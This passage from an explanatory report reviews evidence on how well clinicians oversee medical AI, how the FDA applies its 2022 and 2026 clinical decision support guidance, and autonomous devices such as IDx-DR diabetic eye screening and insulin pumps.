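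The formula also leaves out diseases that the AI finds but the clinician wrongly dismisses. If the clinician dismisses 5% of the AI's correct findings, that adds 4.5 percentage points to the share of cases missed. If the clinician also defers to the AI on 80% of its misses, the pair would miss 12.8% of cases, compared with 10% for the AI alone. This clinician trusts the AI's negative results too much and its positive results too little. A radiologist might well behave this way if most of the AI's alarms are false.

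### Do clinicians do better with AI than without it?

Clinicians usually do better with AI than without it, but they often do no better than the AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found little benefit in an early randomized trial. They gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, using conventional resources either with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it could have scored much higher by following its advice, but they mostly didn't follow it.

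Later trials were more encouraging. *AI Consilium* describes a second trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians made better decisions about how to manage patients when they used GPT-4, but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed patients more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they did. But clinicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. *AI Consilium* also cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, which found that language models help clinicians on average. The benefit varied widely, and journals may have been less likely to publish disappointing results.

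*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were more accurate than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. One plausible explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to ignore advice about it.

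Olawade and colleagues are more optimistic, and say that clinicians and AI together outperform either alone. But their narrative review describes selected studies without pooling the results, so it is weaker evidence on this question. The trials with GPT-4 and CORA also fit the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

These averages don't mean that hospitals should remove clinicians wherever software scores higher. Most of the experiments asked for a single answer to a written question and gave the clinician and the AI the same information. At the bedside, a reviewer may know things that aren't in the record and so could add more than in an experiment, though they would also have less time.

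*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) provides some of the best evidence from real patients. It covers 39,849 visits to 15 primary care clinics run by Penda Health, a company in Kenya. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool based on an OpenAI model that checks their work in the background as they fill in the patient's record, but leaves the decisions to them. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a possible concern, which the clinician can choose to read, and red for a serious concern, which the clinician must look at before going on.

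Physicians who later examined a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult than among those without it. The study found no clear difference in how patients said they had fared. OpenAI helped run the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The Penda study is good evidence for advisory software, but it provides little evidence on whether clinicians can catch an AI's mistakes, because the clinician did the work and the AI checked it. An AI checks every record with the same thoroughness, even at the end of a long shift. When a clinician checks the AI, the review depends on the clinician staying alert through hundreds of outputs that are mostly right.

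### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

Review is harder to design when the AI is much better at the task than the reviewer. In October 2026, a study in *Science* reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had far outscored physicians on simulated cases. Microsoft AI announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulation, which uses 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or AI first sees only a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the physician or AI asks for. Another model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. In MAI-DxO, one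 language model takes the parts of five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and another who objects to expensive tests of little value.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases. Physicians scored 36% with access to textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

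The gap is too large to dismiss, but the simulation leaves out much of a doctor's work. The Gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language, whereas a real patient may be confused, leave out something embarrassing or speak another language. The player never examines a patient, because the Gatekeeper supplies the findings as text. If the player orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result to avoid giving away which tests were useful. A panel of physicians found problems in only 8 of 508 Gatekeeper responses, but an invented result may still differ from what the patient's test would have shown.

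The test cases also can't show how often the system would send a healthy person with a headache for a series of scans, because journals publish complex cases for being unusual, and each has a diagnosis to find. EconoTimes also points out that Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians instead of specialist teams, and that the study did not measure treatment quality or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments.

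The study also did not test a physician reviewing MAI-DxO's answers, but a rough calculation illustrates the difficulty. In 100 complex cases, MAI-DxO would get 17 wrong. If a physician who is right in 36% of such cases reviewed them all, and the physician's errors were unrelated to the system's, the physician would know the right diagnosis in about 6 of those 17 cases but have the wrong one in about 53 of the 83 that MAI-DxO got right. A physician who overruled the system at every disagreement would therefore introduce far more errors than they corrected.

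To be useful, a reviewer would need to tell the 6 cases from the 53. This may be possible because people can often see that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. A physician might know that the supposedly diseased organ has already been removed, or could order one more test before starting a dangerous treatment. For a system this accurate, asking the reviewer to check particular facts and risks may make more sense than asking them to repeat the whole diagnosis.

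### Clinicians can lose the skills they need

A clinician who relies on AI for long enough may become worse at doing the task without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four centers in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centers had introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

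The researchers compared 795 of these unassisted colonoscopies from before the AI arrived with 648 from afterward. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. The drop is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the study covered only a few months before and after the AI arrived.

But the study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. The patients who had unassisted colonoscopies after the change may have differed from those before it, or the doctors may have been busier. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, then test all of them without it. Until someone runs one, loss of skill is a plausible risk, but we don't know how large it is.

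Lost skill raises *h*, the clinician's own miss rate, in the formula for joint misses. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cases and the clinician defers to it on 20% of those misses. If *h* rises from 15% to 25%, the share of cases that both miss rises only from 3.2% to 4%. The danger is greater when the software fails and the clinician has to work alone, because they would then miss 25% of cases instead of 15%. A hospital that relies on its staff to take over during a failure therefore has a reason to make them practice without AI.

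### What a reviewer needs

Some researchers have concluded that human review often does little more than reassure people. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) describes it as mostly symbolic, partly because clinicians work under constraints that stop them from questioning an AI's output properly. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen propose four conditions for effective review in a commentary for *npj Digital Medicine*, summarized in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. The clinician must understand the system, have enough time to check its work, have the authority to reject its advice, and be able in practice to step in.

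General knowledge about AI does not seem to be enough for clinicians to catch its mistakes. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training, and the flawed recommendations still misled them. Telling clinicians which outputs to doubt may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a red, yellow or green light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied these ratings.

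The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. Because they received both kinds of information together, we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The warnings also depend on the other models detecting the error. If all of them made the same mistake, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong answer, which might be as persuasive as a misleading citation.

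The time needed for review is easier to calculate, and hospitals could do so before they buy a system. If a program produces 120 outputs a day and a proper review takes three minutes, reviewing them all takes six hours a day. If the hospital allows 30 minutes, each output gets 15 seconds. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed bad advice, so time alone doesn't guarantee a good review. Price adds that health professionals are already short of time and burned out on computer work, and that regulators who assume otherwise may be relying on reviews that no one has time to do.

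Authority means that a clinician can reject the AI's recommendation without needing permission or expecting punishment. A nurse may spot a dangerous dose but lack the power to change it. A doctor may formally have that power but work for a hospital that questions every override and no acceptances. None of the trials measured this pressure, since the physicians risked nothing by disagreeing with the software.

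A clinician's ability to intervene depends on both the software and the treatment. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that clinicians must be able to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of a decision. If a doctor notices the AI's error only after giving a clot-dissolving drug, knowledge, time and authority no longer help.

Several researchers have tested having clinicians record their own judgment before they see the AI's, but clinicians can still give up a right answer afterward. All of the physicians who used CORA answered alone first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether the clinician or the AI gave an opinion first, so the order may matter less than supporters of recording judgments first hope.

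Showing the clinician's judgment to the AI also carries a risk. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes tests of language models on 61 cases, with 20 runs of each. The models received no outside view of the case, an expert's view, or a deliberately misleading one. A clinician's input could improve a model's recommendations or make them harmful. An AI that has read the doctor's mistaken diagnosis may agree with it, and the doctor could take this as independent confirmation. It is safer for the doctor and the AI to each reach a view before seeing the other's.

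Even if recording clinicians' judgments before they see the program's output does little to prevent errors, it lets a hospital measure whether their review makes a difference. If clinicians end up agreeing with the program in 95% of cases, the program might nearly always be right, or the clinicians might nearly always defer to it. With their first answers on record, the hospital can check which answer was right when they changed their minds, and estimate how often they abandon a correct judgment.

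## When does US law treat clinical advice software as a medical device?

US law excludes software that advises clinicians from medical device regulation if the software lets them check the basis for its advice and meets certain other conditions. Congress created this exclusion in *114th Congress Public Law 255*, better known as the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016. Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software* reports the argument of Bradley Thompson, a regulatory lawyer, that the FDA should not regulate software whose recommendations a physician can double-check, because it is only supporting the physician's own practice.

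### The four criteria

Software must meet all four of the act's criteria to qualify. The examples below come from FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on how it interprets them:

| Criterion | Software that meets it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns of repeated measurements | Uses a single blood sugar result from a laboratory | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
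| 2. It displays or analyzes medical information, about a patient or in general | Uses a clinician's written report of an abnormal heart rhythm | Uses the electrical tracing of the heartbeat |
| 3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations | Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for glaucoma | Gives a patient an insulin dose |
| 4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them | Shows which guideline it applied and how the patient matches it | Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without disclosing what information it used |

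The first criterion depends on the type of data, no matter how easily a clinician could check the output. The insulin program described earlier analyzes two weeks of glucose monitor readings, so it would be a device even if a doctor carefully reviewed every dose. A program that used laboratory blood sugar results to give a doctor a list of next steps for a patient with prediabetes could qualify for the exclusion. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between one measurement and a continuous stream, but doesn't specify the point at which data become a pattern. In its examples, a patient's average daily step count is acceptable, but hourly oxygen and heart rate readings are a pattern.

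Software with a medical purpose is regulated as a device if it fails even one criterion. It can still be sold, though some products need FDA clearance or approval first. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), the FDA had authorized more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, including 295 that year. Randomized trials supported fewer than 2% of the cleared devices, so authorization does not prove that a device improves patients' health.

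Many of these devices only give advice, so the exclusion covers only some advisory software. For example, software that highlights a possible tumor on a scan fails the first criterion, even though a radiologist decides what to do about it. The act separately excludes administrative and population health software. If a product combines excluded functions with device functions, the FDA regulates only the device functions, but it may consider how the excluded functions affect them.

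### A narrow reading, then a looser one

The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, but developers use it to judge whether they need the agency's permission. After drafts in 2017 and 2019, the agency issued the final version, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in 2022. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* says the final version reads the exclusion significantly more narrowly than the 2019 draft did. According to MedTech Dive, the final version brought several programs that predict the risk of stroke or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) under FDA oversight.

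Many critics thought Congress had intended a wider exclusion. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb and others expected developers to limit what their products could do to avoid device regulation. In 2023, the CDS Coalition petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance. The agency refused in January 2025 and defended its position. It loosened some of the same rules a year later, as National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026) points out.

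The FDA published the new guidance on January 6, 2026, without first asking for public comment. The main differences are:

| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Makes the software a device | Still makes it a device, but the FDA won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a specific disease | Makes the software a device | No general rule, and the FDA won't enforce device requirements for some longer-term scores |
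| Urgent decisions | Fail the third and fourth criteria | Fail the fourth criterion |
| Explaining the method | Developers should summarize the logic or methods | Developers can summarize the general approach, in as much detail as the user needs |

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA kept many of its earlier policies, so the revised guidance is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

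### When only one option makes sense

In 2022, the FDA objected to software that gives a single recommendation because of automation bias. It argued that clinicians are more likely to accept a recommendation without considering other information when they are given one answer than when they choose from a list. But Covington notes that this seemed to force developers to offer a list even when only one option was clinically appropriate. Adding a worse treatment would not make the patient safer, and a hurried doctor might choose it.

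The FDA now handles these cases through enforcement discretion, choosing not to enforce requirements that legally apply. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that developers get the same result as if the software were not a device, but the FDA can withdraw the policy if it sees a need. Marty Makary, the commissioner who announced the change, had resigned by June 2026, according to RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026). A later commissioner could reverse the policy without a change in the law.

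Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) goes further and says that software that gives a single recommendation can now fall outside the definition of a device. One new example in the guidance supports this. The FDA does not count software as a device when it tells a professional that a patient fits the approved use of a particular cancer drug. In general, though, the FDA still says that software fails the third criterion if it outputs a specific diagnosis or treatment.

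The FDA does not explain how to decide when only one option is "clinically appropriate". Suppose three antibiotics can treat a bladder infection. If all three are suitable for the patient, software that shows only the best one would seem to fall outside the policy. If an allergy rules out one and a kidney problem rules out another, the same output would fall within it. A developer can't know in advance which situation a patient will be in.

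One of the FDA's examples suggests a solution, in which software lists several possible diagnoses when they are plausible and gives only one when the alternatives are highly improbable. But someone still has to decide what counts as highly improbable, and that will usually be the developer when it designs the software.

### Risk scores and the next 24 hours

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA stated that any risk score for a specific disease was a specific output, which made the software a device. It deleted that statement in 2026 and now gives examples of scores for which it does not intend to enforce device requirements.

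One such program estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks. It uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. If the program instead predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it as a device, even if nothing else changes. A doctor has time to look through the inputs behind a high long-term risk and discuss treatment at the next appointment, but may have to send a patient at high risk in the next 24 hours to the hospital immediately.

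The program also comes under FDA oversight if it uses genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation. A doctor can't sensibly judge a prediction that depends on a gene variant whose meaning nobody has established.

Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA leaves the boundary between these time frames unclear. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. But it treats software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily readings as a device that supports time-critical decisions. It does not say how far ahead that software predicts, so the maker of a seven-day or 30-day score has to guess how the FDA would treat it.

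They also worry that scores nobody has properly validated may be unsafe. A doctor can see that a program used smoking and blood pressure, and agree that both matter, but still be unable to tell whether a patient's risk is 12% or 20%. Checking the number requires data on many patients. The FDA recommends that developers describe their validation studies to users, but under enforcement discretion it does not check those studies before the product goes on sale.

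### A radiologist's findings or the image itself

Suppose a radiologist looks at a chest scan and records an 8-millimeter nodule in the right lung. Software could turn this finding into a summary for the patient's report and recommend a follow-up scan based on clinical guidelines. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if a professional reviews, revises and finalizes the report.

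If the software itself measures the nodule, it is a device because it analyzes a medical image. It is also a device if it bases its diagnostic recommendation on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources, such as clinical guidelines or peer-reviewed studies.

The distinction is reasonable when it comes to checking. The radiologist can compare the summary with their own findings in a minute, but would have to return to the scan to check the image-analysis software's measurement. The summary program isn't necessarily better for patients, though, because it can't find a second nodule that the radiologist overlooked, while the image-analysis software might.

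The FDA gives several other pairs, in which a change in the data or the urgency brings the software under its oversight:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Recommends a treatment plan for a patient diagnosed with cognitive impairment | Also analyzes brain scans |
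| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends a course of care for sudden back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the longer-term risk of death after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay, using near real-time measurements |

### What makes a basis reviewable

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients. They should also identify the information the software needs and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and identify anything missing or unexpected in the data. Developers may take a different approach if it still lets a professional independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

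Two of the FDA's examples show that these details can determine whether a program is a device. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and give a professional a ranked list of approved treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program meets the fourth criterion because it provides the full reports of the studies, summarizes the strength of each, and identifies the ones that most closely match the patient. The depression program doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest matches, so it is a device.

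A large amount of training data doesn't make up for a missing explanation. The mammogram program in the table of criteria learned from 100,000 cases at 10 sites, and its maker reported summary results. The FDA still treats it as a device, partly because doctors can't tell whether their own patients resemble the ones in those cases, or which facts most influenced a recommendation.

The new guidance puts more emphasis on usability, recommending that developers put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader. This could help busy clinicians, who are more likely to read a short explanation than a 40-page technical document. The guidance also lets companies reveal less about how their products work, a change that Gonzalez and Newberger expect companies with proprietary technology to welcome.

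*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that generative AI may be unable to meet the fourth criterion in any meaningful way. A language model produces its answer through calculations that a doctor can't inspect. If asked for its reasons, the model generates more text, which may not reflect how it reached the answer. The model may also cite a real study that doesn't support its claim, and the doctor won't notice without reading the study.

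This objection is strongest if "basis" means the model's internal calculations. The FDA seems to require less than that, since it lets developers describe their methods in general terms and lists AI techniques as one example. A doctor could check a chatbot's recommendation against a guideline and the patient's record without knowing how the model works. But they would have to read the guideline, and the physicians who used CORA often abandoned right answers when a source only seemed to support a wrong one.

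Covington notes that the FDA hasn't explained how products such as medical chatbots for clinicians could meet the criteria. The agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that drafting guidance on generative AI is among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

### Why urgent advice fails

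Software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion, however well it explains its recommendations, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the explanation. For example, software that detects signs of sepsis in a patient's record and alerts staff is a device. So is software that uses a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke to advise whether to start a particular drug, even though it doesn't analyze the scan.

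In the FDA's examples, software that flags a patient's low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, is not a device. The FDA does treat software as a device if it assesses whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and indicates treatment with an antidote, because it supports a time-critical decision. Software for time-critical decisions also doesn't qualify for the single-recommendation policy, which applies only to software that meets the other criteria.

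The FDA justifies this rule by arguing that automation bias increases when people don't have enough time to consider other information. Cooley objects that the agency still cites only one source for this concern, a 2004 aeronautics paper. The trials described earlier are more relevant evidence, and they suggest that automation bias also affects decisions that aren't urgent.

Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has the authority to make this rule. The act doesn't mention time-critical decisions, and in 2022 Thompson accused the agency of adding to the law, according to BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*. At that time, the FDA argued that urgent advice failed both the third and fourth criteria. It now relies on the fourth, which is easier to defend because reviewing the basis of a recommendation takes time.

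Another part of the act gives the FDA some support. It lets the agency regulate excluded software as a device if the software would probably cause serious harm. In deciding this, the FDA must consider whether a professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the advice. A critic could answer that Congress wanted the agency to address time pressure through this procedure, which requires evidence and public comment, rather than through guidance.

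The January 6 version still said in at least one place that time-critical software failed the third criterion. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review suspected this was an oversight. The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29. According to the revision history, the only change was a minor correction that deleted a leftover reference on pages 13 and 14. The correction didn't change which software is a device. Several examples of urgent software in the reissued guidance still fail "Criterion 3 or 4".

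Covington points out that the FDA has never defined "time-critical". The agency's examples include emergencies such as strokes, but also the prediction of hospitalization for heart failure, where a doctor might well have a day or two to think.

### Advice to patients

Software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers remains a device, because the third criterion requires the user to be a health professional. The FDA's broad definition of that term includes nurses, pharmacists and social workers as well as doctors. A patient who uses software to calculate a mealtime insulin dose has no health professional to check the dose, and the FDA also considers the decision time-critical.

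Not every health app needs the FDA's permission. The agency has other policies for patient software, and under some of them it doesn't enforce device requirements. Before 2022, it proposed such a policy for certain decision support software aimed at consumers, but left it out of both final versions of the guidance. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance also contains no new policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers for the public.

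### Could review, or does review?

The main weakness of the fourth criterion is that software can meet it by letting professionals review the basis of its advice, even if none of them do. Suppose two clinics use the same program for choosing blood pressure drugs. Doctors at one check its explanation against the patient's record, while doctors at the other have 15 seconds per patient and accept nearly everything. The program's legal status is the same at both clinics because it depends on what the maker intends the software to do. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* makes a similar criticism of European law, which also relies on intended purpose even though AI's real influence depends on how clinicians behave.

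The usual reply is that the FDA regulates products, not medical practice. Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) makes this point about the 2026 guidance, which covers software functions and not what clinicians do. A maker can't control how many patients a clinic books in an hour. If a product's status depended on its users' habits, the same product could be a device one day and not the next. Hospitals, courts and medical boards are better placed to deal with a doctor who approves every recommendation without reviewing it.

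This is a good reason not to make the legal status of software depend on each doctor's conduct, but a weaker reason to ignore how people typically use a product. The FDA already predicts clinicians' behavior when it decides that they won't have time to review urgent advice. It could make similar predictions about software that produces hundreds of routine recommendations a day. According to the 2026 guidance, developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Such a test could include some wrong recommendations and a realistic workload to show whether clinicians use the explanation to catch errors.

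Developers generally judge for themselves whether their software qualifies for the exclusion, and the FDA doesn't review qualifying software before sale. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue that safety research must keep up with the use of these tools now that the FDA has relaxed its requirements.

Congress left some safeguards. The FDA can still regulate software that meets the criteria for its highest-risk class of devices. To bring other excluded decision support back under regulation, it must publish its evidence of likely serious harm and allow at least 30 days for public comment. That evidence may be hard to collect because makers of excluded software, unlike device makers, don't have to report serious injuries to the FDA. Congress also required the health department to report every two years on the risks and benefits of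 excluded software, but a doctor who follows bad advice may never realize that the software contributed to the harm.

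## Which devices may decide or act without a clinician reviewing each case?

A few devices already make decisions about individual patients without a clinician reviewing each decision. A program in a primary care clinic can rule out diabetic eye disease, an insulin pump can change its user's dose overnight, and in Europe software can report a chest X-ray as normal before any radiologist has seen it. AI has been used more cautiously in breast screening. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, it reduced the number of radiologists reading most scans from two to one, but a radiologist still read every scan.

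### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Regular exams can find this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, while it is still treatable. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have the exams on schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial tested IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in April 2018 as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Abràmoff founded the company that makes it.

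A clinic staff member, who needs only four hours of training, takes two photographs of each eye. The program checks their quality and prompts staff to retake them if necessary. It then checks for signs of damage, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines its findings into one of two results. If the program detects more than mild retinopathy, the clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist; if it doesn't, the patient should have another test in 12 months, according to the FDA's announcement, as reported by Drug Discovery and Development. If the photographs are too poor to analyze, the clinic should repeat the test or refer the patient, according to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*.

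A specialist should therefore examine everyone the program flags, but nobody rechecks a negative result.

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Expert readers, who had better images and didn't know the program's results, provided the reference diagnosis. For the 819 patients with complete results, the two compared as follows:

| Expert readers | Program detected disease | Program did not detect disease |
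|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy (198 patients) | 173 | 25 |
| Mild or no retinopathy (621 patients) | 65 | 556 |

This gives a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The software's targets were 85% and 82.5%, close to the 85% and 80% that England's eye screening program expects of human graders. After a statistical adjustment, the plausible range for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure may be below the 85% target. However, the software detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease.

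About 4% of the negative results were wrong. The FDA considered this acceptable partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later test may find cases the first one missed. But that only helps patients who come back. Suppose the program misses 13% of patients with the disease, and has an independent 13% chance of missing each of them again a year later. If everyone returns, fewer than 2% remain undetected after two tests. If only half return, about 7% do. The FDA also noted that patients should still see an eye specialist as usual, but this is less reassuring because the device is largely intended for patients who don't see one.

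The program also does not detect other diseases, because it looks only for retinopathy. Six patients in the trial had a feature of the optic nerve that can indicate glaucoma, and the program did not flag them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma. The product carries a warning that patients should not rely on it for any other disease, but a patient who hears that an eye test was negative could easily assume that it ruled out other eye diseases too.

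### Does eye screening work outside the trial?

ACCESS, a randomized trial in young people with diabetes, supports Price's point that some patients would otherwise get no eye exam. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that everyone offered autonomous AI screening at a diabetes appointment completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those who received a conventional referral. Of the patients with abnormal AI results, 64% then saw an eye specialist.

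Suppose 1,000 such patients have retinopathy. Conventional referral would get about 220 of them examined. A program with 87% sensitivity would flag 870 and miss 130. About 560 of those flagged would see a specialist, more than twice as many as with conventional referral.

These results don't carry over to every product. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested eight systems on images from 202,886 screening visits in London. The researchers had no commercial interest in any of the systems. Sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. The systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no retinopathy, so the worst would have sent most of these people on to a human grader. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health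 Settings* found that another system, used at a public clinic in India, caught 78.9% of the cases that needed referral and only 26.5% of cases of macular edema, a swelling that can threaten central vision.

Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists three systems with FDA clearance: IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), EyeArt and AEYE-DS. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials in which AEYE-DS had sensitivities of 92% to 93% with one photograph of each eye. The margins of error were wide enough that AEYE-DS may be no more sensitive than IDx-DR. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a handheld version from IDx-DR's maker that also takes one photograph of each eye.

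Few patients seem to have benefited so far. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using IDx-DR, but Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say the first two systems account for less than 0.1% of US screenings. They blame slow photography and the need to widen some patients' pupils with eye drops. Several of them work for the maker of AEYE-DS, so they have an interest in criticizing older products, but 24% of the patients in the IDx-DR trial did need the drops.

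### The maker accepts liability

IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts liability for the program's diagnoses in its contracts, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines medical AI as autonomous only if its creator assumes medical liability. The American Medical Association similarly holds that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses and carry suitable insurance, according to the policies reprinted in its *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026).

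This keeps the clinician from becoming a "liability sink" and gives the maker a financial reason to fix errors. But the clinic is still responsible for using the product properly. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* reports the view that makers should be liable only when a provider uses the product correctly and for its approved purpose. If a clinic used IDx-DR on someone already diagnosed with retinopathy, for example, it could be liable for the result.

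The protection this gives a clinic also depends on its contract with the developer. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, point out that developers may cap what they owe a hospital, or require the hospital to cover harm that its own staff cause. They expect the law to become clear only as courts decide cases.

### Defibrillators and insulin pumps

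Some devices go further and treat the patient. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers an electric shock when it detects a rhythm that would otherwise kill within minutes. Nobody approves the shock, and the patient may already be unconscious.

The portable defibrillators in airports and offices decide whether a shock is needed without a clinician's review. The device analyzes the patient's heart rhythm and allows a shock only if it detects a rhythm that needs one. The bystander attaches the pads, checks that nobody is touching the patient, and often presses the button that delivers the shock, but does not assess the rhythm. An unnecessary shock is painful and occasionally dangerous, but failing to give a necessary one is usually fatal, and there is no time to find a cardiologist.

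Automated insulin delivery systems make many small dosing decisions throughout the day and night. A sensor estimates the patient's blood sugar, an algorithm calculates how much insulin they need, and a pump delivers it. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that use sensor feedback in this way to control a body measurement such as blood sugar. Its other examples include ventilators that adjust a patient's oxygen and machines that adjust anesthetic gas, but not defibrillators.

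The guidance isn't binding, but it sets out the features that the FDA wants makers to consider:

| Feature | What it does | How it might work in an insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | Prevent automatic treatment until the device has enough information | The pump waits for a reliable sensor reading |
| Delivery limits | Restrict the dose, its rate of change and the total over time | The pump counts insulin that the body hasn't yet used before giving more |
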